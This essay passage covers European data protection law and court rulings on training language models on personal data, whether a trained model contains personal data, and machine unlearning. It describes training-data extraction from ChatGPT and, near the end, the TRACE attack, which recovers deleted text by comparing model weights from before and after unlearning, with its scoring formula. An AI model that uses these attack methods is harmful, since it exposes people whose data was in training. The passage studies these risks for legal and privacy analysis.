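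Such definitions would have exposed most of the flaws they found, because the researchers would have had to state that their attacker had already read the originals. Even with such definitions, somebody in Karsund would still have to go through the local newspaper and count the patients it has written about.

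## What regulators and courts have decided

European data protection law raises two questions about a language model trained on people's text: whether the developer may collect personal data and train on it, and whether the finished model contains personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. A developer can collect text unlawfully and still produce a model that contains no personal data, or collect it lawfully and produce one that repeats somebody's address. If the model does contain personal data, every company that stores or runs it has duties towards the people concerned.

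### Permission to train

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Developers cannot ask everyone on the web for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest". The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three conditions for this: the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real; the company must have no less intrusive way to pursue it; and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect, for example whether they knew that their data was online. People also have a right to object. Privacy International doubts that indiscriminate scraping can meet these conditions, partly because hardly anyone before 2022 could have expected their data to be used to train language models.

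The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as facts about health or religion, which companies are banned from using outside narrow exceptions. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on data collected in bulk. Under that judgment, the ban covers the whole collection if it includes even one sensitive item that the company cannot separate out when collecting it and no exception applies. Read literally, this would rule out almost any web corpus, since researchers find illnesses and convictions in such corpora. The EDPB left this problem outside the scope of its opinion.

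Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, brought the best-known case. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the case began with press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 that had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante banned ChatGPT for a few weeks and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It accused the company of failing to report the breach, inform users properly, check their ages and run a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered. It also said OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before the training started. The Garante did not have to decide whether a valid basis could exist.

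The court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), deals only with which country's authority was competent. The GDPR assigns cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment. In February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its only European establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a case moves to the new authority at any point before a final decision. She did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds, so the judgment does not decide whether the company committed the alleged violations.

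PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) criticises the judgment, arguing that it may leave nobody able to rule on what OpenAI did before 2024, because the judge did not find that Ireland's authority had power over that period. The Garante has continued to pursue chatbot companies. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* (2026), but the faults it announced concerned user information, late paperwork and the protection of minors.

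A German court has dealt with training more directly, though only in urgent proceedings. In May 2025 a consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused on 23 May, a few days before the training was due to start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that intruded less. It also gave weight to Meta's plans to use only posts that were already public, leave out identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let users object.

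Those precautions protect users less than they seem to, because posts without names still contain indirect identifiers. The court's treatment of sensitive details about other people is weaker still. It reasoned that the ban on using such details takes effect only when the person concerned asks for their removal, as with search engines. But people may not know that a friend has posted about their illness. The court reviewed the evidence only summarily, so another court could decide differently after a full hearing.

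Regulators outside the EU have raised similar issues. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilian users' posts. It lifted the order about two months later, when Meta agreed to inform people better and make it easier to object. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interest was the only legal basis available for training on scraped personal data. It expects developers to show why they could not obtain suitable data another way.

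### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle the question by changing the law. Its Digital Omnibus would let companies rely on legitimate interest for AI training. It would also have treated data as personal only for a company that can identify the person, as Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains.

The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the new definition of personal data but kept the idea about training. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI models on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. White adds that the position includes safeguards meant to allow sensitive data in training, which could ease the problem of a single sensitive item in a web corpus.

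The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically override people's rights. It calls the safeguards empty because the right to object and the duty to organise compliance already exist. If developers would still have to weigh their interests against the rights of the people concerned, the proposed article would mostly confirm the EDPB's existing approach. Otherwise, people would lose their main protection against training they could not have expected.

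None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and the institutions will then negotiate a final text.

### Whether the finished model contains personal data

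Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that a model contains only fragments of words and numerical relations between them, which do not refer to any particular person. It added that a match between an answer and the training text could be a coincidence, and that extracting personal data generally took more effort than the law requires regulators to consider. On this view, a company can use a model without breaking data protection law even if the developer trained it unlawfully, and people can demand correction or erasure of what a chatbot says about them but not of anything in the model.

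The EDPB took a different position that December, after Ireland's authority told it that national regulators had no common one. It considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. Some models are never anonymous, such as one that a developer has tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For other models, the EDPB asks how likely each of these is:

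- someone extracts personal data about a person in the training data directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data from the model's answers, whether deliberately or by accident.

The model is anonymous only if both likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and the available technology. They may therefore treat a model that only a hospital's staff can use differently from one that anyone can download.

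Both authorities accept that the effort needed to extract personal data matters, and the evidence on effort favours the EDPB. Nasr and colleagues recovered thousands of passages from ChatGPT for $200, which an ordinary attacker could easily afford. Hamburg's warning about coincidences is sound, since models can guess some email addresses from names. But the EDPB's test may cover guesses too, because it mentions "accurate or inaccurate" personal data that someone could obtain from a model. If Maria Lund was in the training data and a chatbot guesses her email address correctly, the answer relates to her, although a researcher would not count it as memorization.

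The classification also determines what happens after unlawful training. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation should not affect its later use. If the model is not anonymous, a company that obtains it from someone else must check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, as thoroughly as the risks of using the model require.

Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it.

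### Evidence a developer could offer

The EDPB lists kinds of evidence that regulators may consider, from the choice of training text to tests against attacks, and treats none as conclusive. The table shows how the EDPB's test applies to the measurements researchers use.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Records of sources and filters | The developer kept some personal data out of training | What the filters missed and what the model retained |
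| Canaries | How much repetition the model needs to memorize a planted secret | Whether real details in varied wording behave the same way |
| Extraction with true prefixes | How often the model completes the tested passages | Reworded facts, untested passages and better attacks |
| Prompts for personal details, compared with unseen people | Whether the model reveals more than it could guess | Other people and other prompts |
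| Membership inference on randomly withheld records | Which records a given attack can detect | Resistance to stronger attacks |
| Differential privacy | A limit on what any attack can learn from one record | Protection of facts repeated in many records |
| Refusals and output filters | Ordinary users rarely obtain personal data | What someone with the parameters or a new prompt could obtain |

The requirement that the likelihood be insignificant for every person is very demanding. The Karsund hospital could test its model on all 1,000 letters, but a developer that trains on web text does not know whose data it has. Finding no leaks in a million random passages would not rule out thousands of leaks elsewhere in the corpus, and the average attack score can be close to guessing even when a few people are highly exposed.

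Better attacks are also a problem because, as the EDPB states, successful tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Differential privacy avoids this limitation, and the EDPB singles it out as a crucial point for regulators to check. However, VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of text, while the law protects a person, whose details may appear in many sequences. On a strict reading, a developer of a large general-purpose model would therefore struggle to prove that the model is anonymous. If the developer's documents do not convince a regulator, it may find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

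### Whether a model holds a copy

Copyright courts have faced the similar question of whether a model that has memorized works is itself a copy of them. In November 2025, a Munich court found that the model underlying ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which users could obtain in ChatGPT's answers. The same month, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal this point. American courts had not decided the question when Lemley and Cooper reviewed the law in 2026.

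The two rulings may conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The chatbot in the Munich case had reproduced lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely reading of current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss.

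This approach resembles the EDPB's, because both depend on what someone can realistically extract from the model. By either standard, a passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract hardly counts. But privacy law also protects much smaller pieces of information. A model that contains no copy of any hospital letter could still reveal Maria Lund's telephone number, or just the fact that her letter was in the training data. The EDPB lists membership inference, which exposes that fact, among the attacks a developer should test for.

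### Erasing one person's data

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A hospital that trained a model on Maria Lund's letter can easily delete the letter from its files, but this does not change the model. Each training step adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other texts, so no separate set of parameters holds her letter. The hospital could block answers that mention her name, but anyone with the parameters could run the model without the block.

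Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the deleted text. This removes all of the letter's influence but is far too expensive to repeat for every request a large developer receives. Any other document that mentions her seizure also stays in the training data. Borkar and colleagues found that retraining without some people's email addresses can make a model reveal other people's.

The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes required companies to delete entire models. A 2021 settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Deleting a model is effective, but it is an impractical response to one person's request about a chatbot with millions of users.

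Approximate unlearning tries to make a model forget a text by adjusting it further. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. If $L(x)$ is the model's loss on the unwanted text $x$, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ is a small step size, each update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta L(x).$$

This makes the text less probable, but too many updates damage the model's other abilities. Some methods therefore also train on text that the model should keep, or penalise changes in its predictions on that text.

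*TRACE* (2026) shows that these adjustments can reveal the very text they are meant to remove. The attacker has the model's parameters from before and after unlearning, but knows nothing about the deleted text. Every token has its own row of numbers in the model, and unlearning changes the rows of tokens in the deleted text. The attacker compares the two versions, collects the tokens whose rows changed, and assembles them into sentences one token at a time. A promising sentence is fluent according to the old model and much less probable according to the new one. If its perplexities under the old and new models are $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$, its score is

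$$\frac{P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}}{P_{\text{old}}^{\,a}},$$

where the exponent $a$ grows with the length of the sentence, so that fluency counts for more as the sentence gets longer.

Suppose $a$ is 1. A sentence from Maria Lund's deleted letter has a perplexity of 5 under the old model and 400 under the new one, so it scores 79. A jumble of words goes from 3,000 to 3,600. Its perplexity rises by more, but it scores only 0.2 because its perplexity was already high under the old model.

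The researchers fine-tuned open models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters on a set of texts, then applied six unlearning methods to some of those texts. On two standard collections, the attack recovered between 61 and 96 per cent of the deleted texts with every word in the right order, depending on the model and method. A simpler search that used only perplexity recovered at most 48 per cent.

These rates probably overstate the risk to someone mentioned on a single web page, because models tend to retain recent fine-tuning text better than a page from early in pretraining. The attack also requires both sets of parameters, which an ordinary chatbot user does not have. Developers often keep old versions to audit or undo changes, and an employee or intruder might gain access to both. Deleting the old version would prevent this attack, but not if the developer has already released it for download,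 because other people have copies.
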